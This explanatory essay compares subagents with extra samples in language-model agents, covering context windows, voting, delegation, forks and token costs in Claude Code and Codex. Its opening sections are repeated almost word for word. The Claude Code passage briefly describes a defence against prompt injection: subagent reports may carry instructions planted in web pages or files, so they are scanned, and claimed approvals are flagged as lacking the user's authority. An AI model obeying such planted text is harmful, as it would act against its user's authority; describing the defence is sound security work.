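# Separate context windows as the difference between subagents and extra samples

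## What is the difference between a subagent and an extra sample?

A language-model agent is a program that applies a language model to a task over many steps and gives it tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. A developer can use more computation in two ways to improve on a single attempt. The developer can run the model several times on the same prompt and keep the best or most common answer, in which case each answer after the first is called an extra sample. Or the developer can let the agent, called the parent agent, pass part of the job to another run of the model, called a subagent, which works on it separately and reports back.

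Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Use Subagents* that existing work often attributes the main advantage of multi-agent systems to "context isolation", meaning that each subagent runs in its own context window. They object that this explanation is largely qualitative. A more basic problem is that extra samples also run in separate context windows.

### Tokens, sampling and the agent loop

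A language model reads and writes tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In sampling, a program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again to get the next one. Because each token is picked at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

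The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. It is an agent's working memory and has a size limit. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, defines this limit as the maximum number of tokens in one call to the model, counting both input and output. The context load is the number of tokens in the window at a given step.

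An agent fills its context window by running in a loop. Suppose a user reports that an application's settings window fails to save, an example that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes from OpenAI's documentation. The prompt starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's report. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to search the code for whatever handles the Save button. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

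Bolin explains that Codex keeps every request stateless, so each call has to resend the full conversation. Something the agent learned ten rounds ago affects the next output only if it is still in the prompt or in a file the agent reopens. Two runs of one model under the same settings can therefore differ in little besides their starting text, their random sampling and the results their tools return.

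### Extra samples and the selector

Let x be the prompt containing the bug report. Plain sampling runs the model N times on x. Each output is a separate draw from the same distribution, p(· | x), which gives the probability of every possible output for that prompt. A selector must then turn the N outputs into one answer. The selector can be a vote, a test suite or another model acting as judge.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a voting method for questions with short answers. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The harness samples many outputs, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the grade-school math problems of the GSM8K benchmark rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

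For the settings bug, a developer could ask forty times which file contains the fault and choose the file named most often. Asking forty times for a repaired file would not work the same way, because two correct repairs rarely match character for character. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to answers from a fixed set for this reason, though they suggest it could extend to other text with a good measure of whether answers agree.

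Best-of-N selects an answer by score instead of by vote. A reward model, trained to rate answers, scores each of the N outputs, and the harness keeps the one with the highest score. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by their selection strategy, since both generate candidates the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats voting as a kind of best-of-N in which agreement serves as the reward. Either way, the N runs don't interact, and selection happens only after the outputs are generated.

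The value of extra samples depends heavily on that selector. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, the ability to identify the right sample. On a set of competition mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but when voting or a reward model chose the final answer, the share of correct answers rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

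A sample can also be an agent's entire trajectory rather than a single piece of text. For SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs from GitHub, Brown and colleagues gave the model tools for navigating and editing a codebase, and counted each trajectory, with its many tool calls, as one sample. The share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The repository's own tests decided which attempts counted as fixes, so the 56% figure applies to a developer who already has a test for the bug. Each attempt was a full agent with its own context window, searches and edits, but it was still an extra sample because it was another independent run on the same prompt.

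### Delegation in four letters

The parent agent's history, H, is everything in its context window, including the bug report, every file it has read, and every command and result. To delegate a task, the parent agent writes a brief, b, with instructions for a subagent. For the settings bug, the brief might be "reproduce the failure in the browser and report which request goes wrong". The harness then starts a new run of the model with b in an otherwise empty context window.

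That run produces a trajectory, t, a sequence of steps each made up, in Yuan and colleagues' definition, of a new observation and an action. When it finishes, it sends back a return, r, usually a short summary. The parent agent then continues from H, b and r. Side by side:

- Sampling: each y is a draw from p(· | x), and the selector reads all N of them.
- Delegation: b is a draw from p(· | H), t is a draw from p(· | b), r comes out of t, and the parent's next step is a draw from p(· | H, b, r).

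Here p(· | b) represents the whole loop, including tool results, and H does not appear in it. The subagent gets the parent agent's earlier findings only to the extent that b includes them, and the parent agent gets the contents of t only to the extent that r includes them. If the browser session took 30,000 tokens and the return took 200, the parent's context grows by 200 tokens plus the length of the brief.

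Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, built a system that closely follows this pattern. They trained a small model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. At any point in its reasoning, the model can call "spawn" with a list of messages, and each message starts a child run with only that message in its context. A child finishes by calling "join" with the text it returns. In Countdown, a child that finds a solution returns only the winning line of arithmetic, and a child that fails returns no solution. The parent then continues with only its earlier context and the returned messages.

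Coding products depart from the scheme in places. OpenAI's *Subagents* defines a subagent as a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) explains that a Codex subagent starts from a message describing its job, keeps its own conversation and reports back, but works on the same files as the main agent, in the same container. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists other text that a subagent normally receives besides the brief, such as the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. "From b alone" is therefore an idealisation, which is accurate enough for the conversation but not for anything the parent agent has already written to disk.

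### Separate contexts on both sides

Forty samples of the settings bug occupy forty context windows, and none contains any text from the others. The same is true of subagents running in parallel. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which describes a system in the same family as Pan and colleagues', specifies that child threads can't read from one another until they join. Self-consistency samples already meet that specification. So a separate context window alone can't make a subagent different in kind from an extra sample. If it matters, it must be because of something that comes with it, and there are a few candidates.

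The most promising candidate is the starting text. All the samples start from x, the whole task as the developer stated it, while a subagent starts from b, which the parent agent wrote partway through its work and which leaves out most of H. In both arrangements, parallel runs can't see each other's contexts. In delegation, the new run also can't see the parent's context, so it may lack information the parent has, whereas plain sampling has no parent agent.

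In practice, this means somebody has to write b well, a skill that sampling doesn't require of the model. Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes*, tested several models on competition mathematics, first in a single context of 8,000 tokens and then with the option of launching subagents with 8,000 tokens each, for up to 56,000 in all. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well or better with subagents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 37.1% to 16.2% when it had to choose how to delegate. The paper attributes the drop to decisions about what to delegate and how to use the results. That seems right, since the model could solve far more of the same problems in a single window.

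Another possible difference is what happens after the results come back. *ThreadWeaver* distinguishes itself from self-consistency in this way, since samples are complete chains that meet only at the end, whereas a parent branches and joins inside a single trajectory and then continues. The parent agent with the browser report can open the file named in it, find that it looks fine, and send out a second brief, but a majority vote ends the process. I would be wary of relying on this difference alone, though, because an agent can also draw five samples in the middle of a task, take the most common answer and continue from it.

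## What is the difference between a subagent and an extra sample?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model on a task over many steps and gives it tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. A developer can use more computation to try to improve on a single attempt in two ways. The first is to run the model several more times on the same prompt and keep the best or most common answer. Each additional answer is an extra sample. The second is to let the agent pass part of the task to a subagent, which is another run of the model that works separately and reports back. The agent that started the subagent is the parent agent.

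Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, note that existing work often attributes the main advantage of multi-agent systems to "context isolation", meaning that each subagent runs in its own context window. They object that this explanation is largely qualitative. A more basic problem is that extra samples also run in separate context windows.

### Tokens, sampling and the agent loop

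A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In sampling, a program picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Because each token is picked at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary.

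The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. It is an agent's working memory and has a size limit. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, defines this limit as the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call to the model. The context load is the number of tokens in the window at a given step.

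An agent fills its context window by running in a loop. Suppose a user reports that an application's settings window fails to save, an example that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes from OpenAI's documentation. The prompt starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's report. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a search of the code for whatever handles the Save button. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for one user request, and it ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

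Bolin explains that Codex keeps every request stateless, so each call has to resend the full conversation. Something the agent learned ten rounds ago affects the next output only if it is still in the prompt or in a file the agent reopens. Two runs of one model under the same settings can therefore differ in little besides their starting text, the random choices made in sampling, and what their tools return.

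### Extra samples and the selector

Let x be the prompt containing the bug report. Plain sampling runs the model N times on x. Each output is a separate draw from the same distribution, p(· | x), which gives the probability of every possible output for that prompt. A selector then turns the N outputs into one answer. It may be a vote, a test suite or another model acting as judge.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a voting method for questions with short answers. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The harness samples many such outputs, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

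For the settings bug, a developer could ask forty times which file contains the fault and take the most frequent answer. The same vote would not work on forty repaired files, because two correct repairs rarely match character for character. Wang and colleagues limit the method to answers from a fixed set, though they suggest that a good measure of agreement between texts could extend it.

Best-of-N replaces the vote with a score. A reward model trained to rate answers scores each of the N outputs, and the harness keeps the highest-scoring one. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by their selection strategy, since both generate candidates the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the vote as a kind of best-of-N with agreement as the reward. Under either description, the N runs don't interact, and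 the selector reads the outputs only after they have been generated.

The value of extra samples depends heavily on that selector. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, the ability to pick out a right sample. On a set of mathematics problems harder than GSM8K, going from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share of correct final answers chosen by voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

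A sample can also be an agent's entire run. Brown and colleagues tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. They gave the model tools for navigating and editing a codebase, and counted each full trajectory, with its many tool calls, as one sample. The share of issues resolved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The repository's own tests decided which attempts counted, so the 56% figure applies to a developer who already has a test for the bug. Each attempt was a full agent with its own context window, searches and edits, but it was still an extra sample in the ordinary sense because it was another independent run on the same prompt.

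### History, brief, trajectory, return

The parent agent's history, H, is everything in its context window: the bug report, every file it has read, and every command and result. To delegate, the parent agent writes a brief, b, a message containing the subagent's instructions. For the settings bug, the brief might be "reproduce the failure in the browser and report which request goes wrong". The harness then starts a new run of the model with only b in its context window.

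That run produces a trajectory, t, a sequence of steps. Each step, in the definition that Yuan and colleagues use, consists of a new observation and an action. When the subagent finishes, it sends back a return, r, usually a short summary, and the parent agent continues from H, b and r. Side by side:

- Sampling: each output is a draw from p(· | x), and the selector reads all N of them.
- Delegation: b is a draw from p(· | H), t is a draw from p(· | b), r comes out of t, and the parent agent's next step is a draw from p(· | H, b, r).

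Here p(· | b) stands for the whole loop, including tool results. H doesn't appear in it, so what the parent agent found out before delegating reaches the subagent only through b. Similarly, t reaches the parent agent only through r. If the browser session ran to 30,000 tokens and the return to 200, the parent agent's context would grow by 200 tokens plus the length of the brief.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, built a system that follows this pattern almost exactly. They trained a small model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. At any point in its reasoning, the model can call "spawn" with a list of messages, each of which starts a child run with nothing else in its context. A child finishes by calling "join" with the text it returns, which is just the winning line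 of arithmetic if it found a solution and includes no solution path if it failed. The parent then continues with only its earlier context and the returned text.

In places, coding products don't follow this scheme strictly. OpenAI's *Subagents* defines a subagent as a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) adds that the subagent keeps its own conversation and reports back, but works on the same files as the main agent. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists other text that a subagent normally receives besides the brief, such as the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's state. "From b alone" is therefore an idealisation that is accurate enough for the conversation but inaccurate for anything the parent agent has already written to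 disk.

### Separate contexts on both sides

Forty samples of the settings bug occupy forty context windows, and none contains any text from the others. The same is true of subagents running in parallel. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which describes a system in the same family as that of Pan and colleagues, specifies that child threads cannot read from one another until they join, and a set of self-consistency samples already meets that condition. A separate context therefore cannot by itself make a subagent different in kind from an extra sample, and if it matters, it must be because of something that comes with it.

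The most promising candidate for the difference is the starting text. Every sample starts from x, the whole task as the developer stated it. A subagent starts from b, which the parent agent wrote partway through its work and which leaves out most of H. Parallel runs have separate contexts in both arrangements, but delegation also separates the new run from an agent that already has a history. Plain sampling has no such agent, so a new run can't lack information that a parent has already gathered.

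Using a subagent also requires the model to write b well, which sampling does not. *Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition mathematics, first in one context of 8,000 tokens and then with the option to launch subagents that had 8,000 tokens each, for up to 56,000 in all. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well or better with subagents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 37.1% to 16.2% when it had to choose for itself how to delegate. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's difficulty in deciding how to use the extra contexts, which seems right, since it solved far more of the same problems in a single context.

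Subagents and extra samples may also differ in what happens after the run ends, though the difference is not a firm one. *ThreadWeaver* uses it to distinguish its method from self-consistency, which samples complete chains and ends with a majority vote. A parent agent branches and joins inside one trajectory and then continues. For example, after reading the browser report, the parent can open the file that the report names, find that it looks fine, and send out a second brief. But an agent could also draw five samples in the middle of a task, take the most common answer and continue from it.

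Tool access is a weak candidate for the difference, since the samples on SWE-bench Lite also had tools. Shared files may make subagents less isolated from one another than independent samples are, because subagents that edit the same working directory can change what the others read. This depends on configuration, as Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of the repository.

### Exchangeable samples, unequal briefs

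Extra samples start from the same text and are independent draws from one distribution, which makes them what statisticians call exchangeable. This means that every reordering of their outputs is equally probable. If the third and seventeenth of forty runs swapped outputs before the selector read them, the vote would come out the same.

This is why counting votes makes sense. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the samples as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's answer distribution for x, so each further sample is another draw from the same distribution. Losing one of forty samples makes little difference. Exchangeable samples can still go wrong together, because if the model tends to misread the save routine, most of the forty will misread it.

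In the example that Willison quotes, one agent reproduces the failure in a browser, one traces the code path responsible, and one implements the smallest fix once the cause is clear. If the browser agent and the code tracer swapped outputs, the parent agent would get a list of functions where it needed an error message. A vote among the three would be meaningless, and if the browser agent crashed, neither of the others could replace it. Order matters too, because good instructions for the third agent depend on what the other two return.

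In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) base their mathematical model of multi-agent systems on this distinction. "Decomposition" gives successive parts of a task to agents with fresh contexts, with some loss at each handoff. "Redundancy" runs calls in parallel, and their failures are dependent because the calls share a base model. In the model, each has its own benefits and drawbacks, and a system can use either without the other.

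A subagent can still provide only redundancy, however. The agents in *Hermes* can, among other strategies, make independent attempts on the full problem. Three subagents that each receive the whole problem in the same words are interchangeable, so they function as three extra samples from which the parent agent selects. Whether a subagent differs from an extra sample depends on what is in its brief, not on what the product calls it.

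### Forks and context resets

Forks and context resets fall between these cases. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent agent's whole conversation. A context reset clears one agent's conversation, and the agent continues from files or notes. The table compares them with the other arrangements, following Anthropic for the fork and the fresh subagent, Brown and colleagues for the agentic sample, and Li and colleagues for the context reset.

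| | Starting text | Task | What comes back | Who reads it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample | The prompt x | The whole task | One complete output | The selector | One output |
| Agentic sample | The prompt x; tool results accumulate | The whole task | A finished result, such as a code change | The selector, often a test suite | One full attempt |
| Fork | H plus an instruction | A subtask, or another approach to the same one | The final result only | The parent agent | Until the result arrives |
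| Fresh subagent | b plus standing instructions | A subtask | r, usually a summary | The parent agent | Until the return, unless the parent agent resumes it |
| Context reset | The original task plus notes | The rest of the same task | Nothing; the work simply goes on | The next context reads the notes | Until the next reset or the end of the task |

The fork is hard to classify because it is isolated in only one direction. Its context contains all of H, so it starts with all the parent agent's information about the task, but the parent agent receives only r. Anthropic recommends forks for trying several approaches from one starting point, and N forks with the same instruction are N agentic samples from the same prompt, H plus the instruction.

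In a context reset, an agent hands off to its own continuation. In the version Li and colleagues call "digestion", the agent compresses its progress into a digest at the end of a window, and a fresh window opens with the original problem and that digest. Lyu and colleagues instead start new sessions with an empty conversation on code that an earlier session wrote. The new context is as fresh as a subagent's, but the old conversation is no longer in working memory, so there is no parent agent that still holds H and could notice that the notes omitted something.

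## Why do developers give a subagent its own context?

Developers most often say they give a subagent its own context to keep the clutter of a side task out of the parent agent's context window. They also mention speed, specialised instructions and cheaper models. Tracing one delegation through a real product, including the text that passes each way, makes it easier to judge whether those other reasons need a separate context.

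### One search in Claude Code

Willison published the transcript of a small job he gave Claude Code. A page on his blog shows how a chapter has changed between versions, and he wanted darker red or green on the individual characters that had changed within a line. He supplied a screenshot and one sentence of instructions. Claude Code first started a subagent of a built-in type called Explore, which can search code but not edit it. The subagent's brief listed four things to find (the page's templates, Python code, JavaScript and colour styles), along with directories to look in and keywords to try.

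The brief left out the purpose of the job, which was to highlight single characters, but the subagent didn't need it. The subagent returned the file and line numbers of the function that compares versions, and Willison reports that its response contained all the details the parent agent needed to start editing.

Willison hadn't asked for a subagent. In Claude Code the model normally decides whether to use one. According to Anthropic, it bases that decision on the user's request, the current context and a short description of each type of subagent. A user can force the model to use a particular subagent by typing @ and its name, but the model still writes the brief.

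An ordinary subagent's context starts with a system prompt (standing instructions) written for its type, which replaces Claude Code's own. A few details about the environment, such as the working directory, come next, followed by the brief. Most types also load the project's instructions and the snapshot of the repository, but Explore skips both to keep searches fast and cheap. If the project's instructions include a rule to ignore a certain directory, the parent agent has to repeat it in an Explore brief.

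The subagent doesn't receive the conversation, the files the parent agent has read, or the notes that Claude Code saves automatically for the main conversation. It inherits most of the parent agent's tools, but the exceptions include the tool for asking the user a question. If its instructions are ambiguous, it therefore has to guess, or finish and report the problem.

Only the subagent's final report returns to the parent agent. By default, the subagent runs in the background and its report arrives in a later turn, so the parent can keep working. Claude Code scans the report before the model reads it, because the subagent may have read web pages or files that the user never checked and that can contain instructions aimed at the main conversation. The scan marks suspicious passages but does not remove them. The report also has a header warning that any approvals claimed in it do not carry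 the user's authority.

### Codex and the parent agent's history

OpenAI has changed its rules for when a model can start a subagent. An experimental version let Codex start subagents on its own. Later documentation limited them to cases where the user explicitly asked. Currently, local versions of Codex delegate when the user asks or when a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for it. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the highest setting also lets the model delegate on its own.

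A Codex subagent inherits the parent agent's sandbox policy, which limits what its commands can touch. It also inherits the parent's model unless someone configures another. Developers can define custom subagent types with their own instructions. In OpenAI's configuration for the settings bug, the browser agent has instructions to capture the exact steps of the failure and leave the application code alone, and the fixing agent has instructions to make the smallest defensible change. The subagents return summaries, which the main thread combines into its answer.

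How much of the parent agent's history a Codex subagent gets is less clear. The tool that starts a subagent has a setting, "fork_turns", that controls how many turns of the parent conversation go with the brief. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, gives an example in which a parent agent starts three reviewers with the setting at "none", so that each begins without the parent's conversation. A post on the Chinese developer site CSDN quotes the tool's description, which gives the default as "all". In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, users complain that their subagents start with the parent's full conversation and suspect that this is using up their allowances.

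A repost and some complaints are weak evidence about the default, and OpenAI's user guide doesn't make it clear. But if the default is "all", then many Codex subagents are forks, and Lyu and colleagues' description of a subagent starting from a message about its job fits only one setting of the tool. It is safer for a developer who wants a fresh context in Codex to request one.

### Shared files as a second channel

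A subagent's work can reach the parent agent through files as well as through the return. A Claude Code subagent starts in the parent's working directory, so its edits change the files the parent will read next. Suppose the fixing agent repairs the save routine and returns only the word "done". The parent can still open the file and read every changed line. In the notation of the previous section, the parent's next step still depends on H, b and r, but a tool call at that step can bring in text that the trajectory t left on disk.

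Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends that subagents save large outputs, such as reports or code, in external storage and send the parent agent only a reference. This avoids a "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses something. It also keeps the parent's context small until the parent opens the saved work. Reading that work adds tokens to the parent's context, but the parent can choose which parts to read.

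Subagents that share files can also overwrite one another's work if they edit at the same time. OpenAI suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration and running tests, and taking more care with parallel edits. Claude Code can prevent these conflicts by giving a subagent a separate copy of the repository, called a worktree, but the subagent's edits then don't appear in the parent's own files.

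### What a fork gives up

Some subtasks need so much background that writing a good brief would take a lot of work. For these, Anthropic recommends a fork, which has the parent agent's conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Claude Code lets the model start forks by default.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of a fork's long context. Model providers can store the computation for text they have already processed and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. A fork's first request begins with the same text as its parent's, so Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context.

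The fork doesn't start with a short context. If the parent agent has spent an hour on a wrong theory about the settings bug, the fork starts with that work in its context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for reviewing code because a fresh one doesn't inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation, as a fork would. A fork also can't run on a cheaper model or with fewer tools, because it uses the same model and tools as its parent.

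A fork still protects the parent agent's context, because the fork's tool calls stay in its own window. But it loses the other benefit of context isolation, because it has to read the parent agent's history.

### Token arithmetic for three searches

Suppose a parent agent has 40,000 tokens in its context and needs to make three searches of a codebase, each of which takes 60,000 tokens of tool calls and results. If it makes the searches itself, its context grows to 40,000 + 3 × 60,000 = 220,000 tokens. If it delegates them to subagents, and each brief and returned result together take 2,000 tokens, its context grows to 40,000 + 3 × 2,000 = 46,000 tokens.

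Both totals fit in a large modern context window. Willison puts the usual maximum at around 1,000,000 tokens, but says benchmarks often report better results below 200,000. The parent agent that searched for itself has exceeded that lower figure, and the search results stay in its context for every later step.

The subagents still have to process the 174,000 tokens that the parent agent avoided. Suppose that each search takes 20 tool calls that add 3,000 tokens each, and that each subagent also loads 5,000 tokens of standing instructions. Suppose too that the 2,000 tokens each delegated search adds to the parent's context consist of a 500-token brief and a 1,500-token return. The table uses these invented figures to compare the parent agent working alone with three fresh subagents and three forks.

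| | Parent agent alone | Three fresh subagents | Three forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent agent's context afterwards | 220,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Each subagent's context at the end | – | 67,000 | 102,000 |
| All contexts added together | 220,000 | 247,000 | 352,000 |
| Input added up over every model call | 7.9 million | 2.3 million | 4.5 million |

Delegating to fresh subagents takes 12% more tokens than doing the work in one context, counting the final length of every context. The three copies of the standing instructions account for 15,000 of the extra tokens. The briefs and returns account for the other 12,000, because each one appears in both the subagent's window and the parent's.

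The last row gives a different result because each call to the model resends the whole conversation. If one agent makes all sixty tool calls, it resends its original 40,000 tokens every time, plus everything it has found so far. A fresh subagent resends only its own short history. Prompt caching makes much of the repeated input cheaper, so the bill won't fall in proportion to the drop from 7.9 to 2.3, but delegation can plausibly save money even when it adds text.

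All of this assumes that the subagents do the same work the parent agent would have done, which they often don't. They may reread files the parent has already read, or search for longer than one agent would have. OpenAI warns that subagent workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, since each subagent does its own model and tool work.

The length of the parent agent's context also depends on how much its subagents return. If each subagent in the example returned 20,000 tokens instead of 1,500, the parent's context would end at 101,500 tokens. If a lookup takes only 1,500 tokens, a 2,000-token handoff leaves the parent with a longer context than doing the lookup itself.

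### The reasons developers give

In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic lists preserving context as the first benefit of subagents, ahead of restricted tools, reusable configurations, focused system prompts and cheaper models. It recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with logs, search results or file contents that nobody will need again.

OpenAI also starts with context when it explains Codex subagents, and discusses time savings later. It uses "context pollution" to mean useful information getting buried under noisy output, and "context rot" to mean performance declining as a conversation fills up with less relevant detail. How much performance actually declines is a question for experiments.

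Willison says most explicitly that the main value of subagents is preserving the root agent's context and managing operations that use many tokens. He warns against splitting work among dozens of specialists, arguing that the root agent can debug or review its own output if it has tokens to spare.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on its models, lists the reasons in a different order, with parallel execution first and focused context second. This is probably because the kind of work is different. A coding session may already be hours long when the model delegates, so it has a history to protect, whereas an application that sends one request to compare two proposals has hardly any.

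Speed is a benefit, but it can't explain Willison's example, in which the parent agent paused while a single subagent searched. It also doesn't distinguish subagents from extra samples, since forty samples can run at once too. Each parallel run needs a context window, but not necessarily a fresh one. Three forks, each starting with a copy of the parent's context, can search at the same time just as three new subagents can.

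Specialised instructions and tools don't strictly require a new context either. A developer could change an agent's system prompt or remove its editing tools halfway through a task and keep the conversation. But giving specialised tools to a subagent does save space in the main context, because the model has to read a description of every tool it has. Anthropic suggests connecting some external tools only to a subagent, so that their descriptions never enter the main conversation.

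Developers can also run a subagent on a cheaper model. In its configuration for the settings bug, OpenAI runs the agent that traces the code on gpt-5.6-luna, which it recommends for clear, repetitive or high-volume tasks. A developer could also draw extra samples from a cheap model, but a subagent with its own context can start from a 500-token brief instead of a 40,000-token conversation. A smaller model may also have a context window too small for a long conversation.

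A separate context also helps when developers want an independent opinion, because it leaves out the earlier discussion. Anthropic recommends using a subagent to check work before a commit, so that the reviewer's context doesn't include the trade-offs considered or the approaches rejected in the main conversation. Clearing the conversation would give an equally fresh view, but it would lose the history, which using a subagent preserves.

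As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's guide also recommends delegating when a task involves exploring ten or more files or three or more independent pieces of work. It advises against delegating small fixes, edits to the same file, and sequences in which each step depends on the full output of the last. The guide gives no measurements for these thresholds, but they make sense if delegation saves context by returning a short summary. A search through ten files can usually be summarized briefly, unlike a step whose full output is needed for the next one.

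### Anthropic's research system

The best-known figures in favour of subagents come from Anthropic's June 2025 description of the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more. It saves its plan to external memory at the beginning, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

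Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 4 agent with a multi-agent system in which Opus 4 led subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal research evaluation, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better. Anthropic gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

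Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind the 90.2%. If it is a relative gain on a scale that stops at 100%, the single agent scored at most about 52.6% (100 / 1.902), which left plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic also notes that the system did especially well on questions that need several independent searches, so a gain this large shouldn't be expected on other kinds of questions.

In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. This suggests that a multi-agent system uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. These are averages over Anthropic's usage, and the ratio on the internal evaluation may have been different.

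Anthropic also analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for hard-to-find information on the web. Token usage alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

That explanation fits extra samples about as well as it fits subagents. If performance depended only on how many tokens a system used for searching, a system that used four times as many would do better, token usage would explain most of the variance, and a developer could get the same gain by running the single agent four times and picking the best answer. Separate contexts would be just one convenient way to use more tokens.

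Separate contexts could instead be essential, if one agent with an overfull window can't make good use of more tokens. In that case the multi-agent system would still win, and token usage would still explain most of the variance, because the systems with more contexts could use more tokens. Anthropic's interpretation is close to this, as it says the finding supports distributing work across separate context windows to add capacity for parallel reasoning. The published figures don't favour either explanation.

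The same article gives some evidence that performance doesn't depend only on the number of tokens. Performance improved more from upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7. But this compares different models, so it isn't evidence about how to arrange the contexts of one model. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have had to give the single Opus 4 agent as many tokens as the whole team, for instance in several attempts with a selector or in one long run with context resets.

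The article shows how much the result depends on the briefs. At first the lead agent wrote short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic found that each brief needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Three extra samples might also have duplicated one another, but repetition is expected among samples and can be used in a vote. When subagents that were supposed to research different things repeat one another, part of the topic goes unresearched.

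### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's article appeared, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an argument against this kind of architecture. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a hypothetical parent agent that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The parent asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the original. The parent then has to combine two parts that don't belong together.

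Yan argues that sending each subagent the original request along with its brief is not enough. In a real product, the conversation has usually gone on for several turns, and the parent agent may have read files and run commands to decide how to divide the work. Any of those details could change what the subtask means. His first principle is therefore to share full agent traces, not only individual messages. In the notation used earlier, he wants the subagent to have H, not just b.

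A fork would satisfy that principle but not Yan's second, that "actions carry implicit decisions". Two forks that start with the same full history still can't see each other's work. If nobody specified a visual style beforehand, one may draw the background in one style while the other draws the bird in another. He prefers a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to compress the history if it grows too long.

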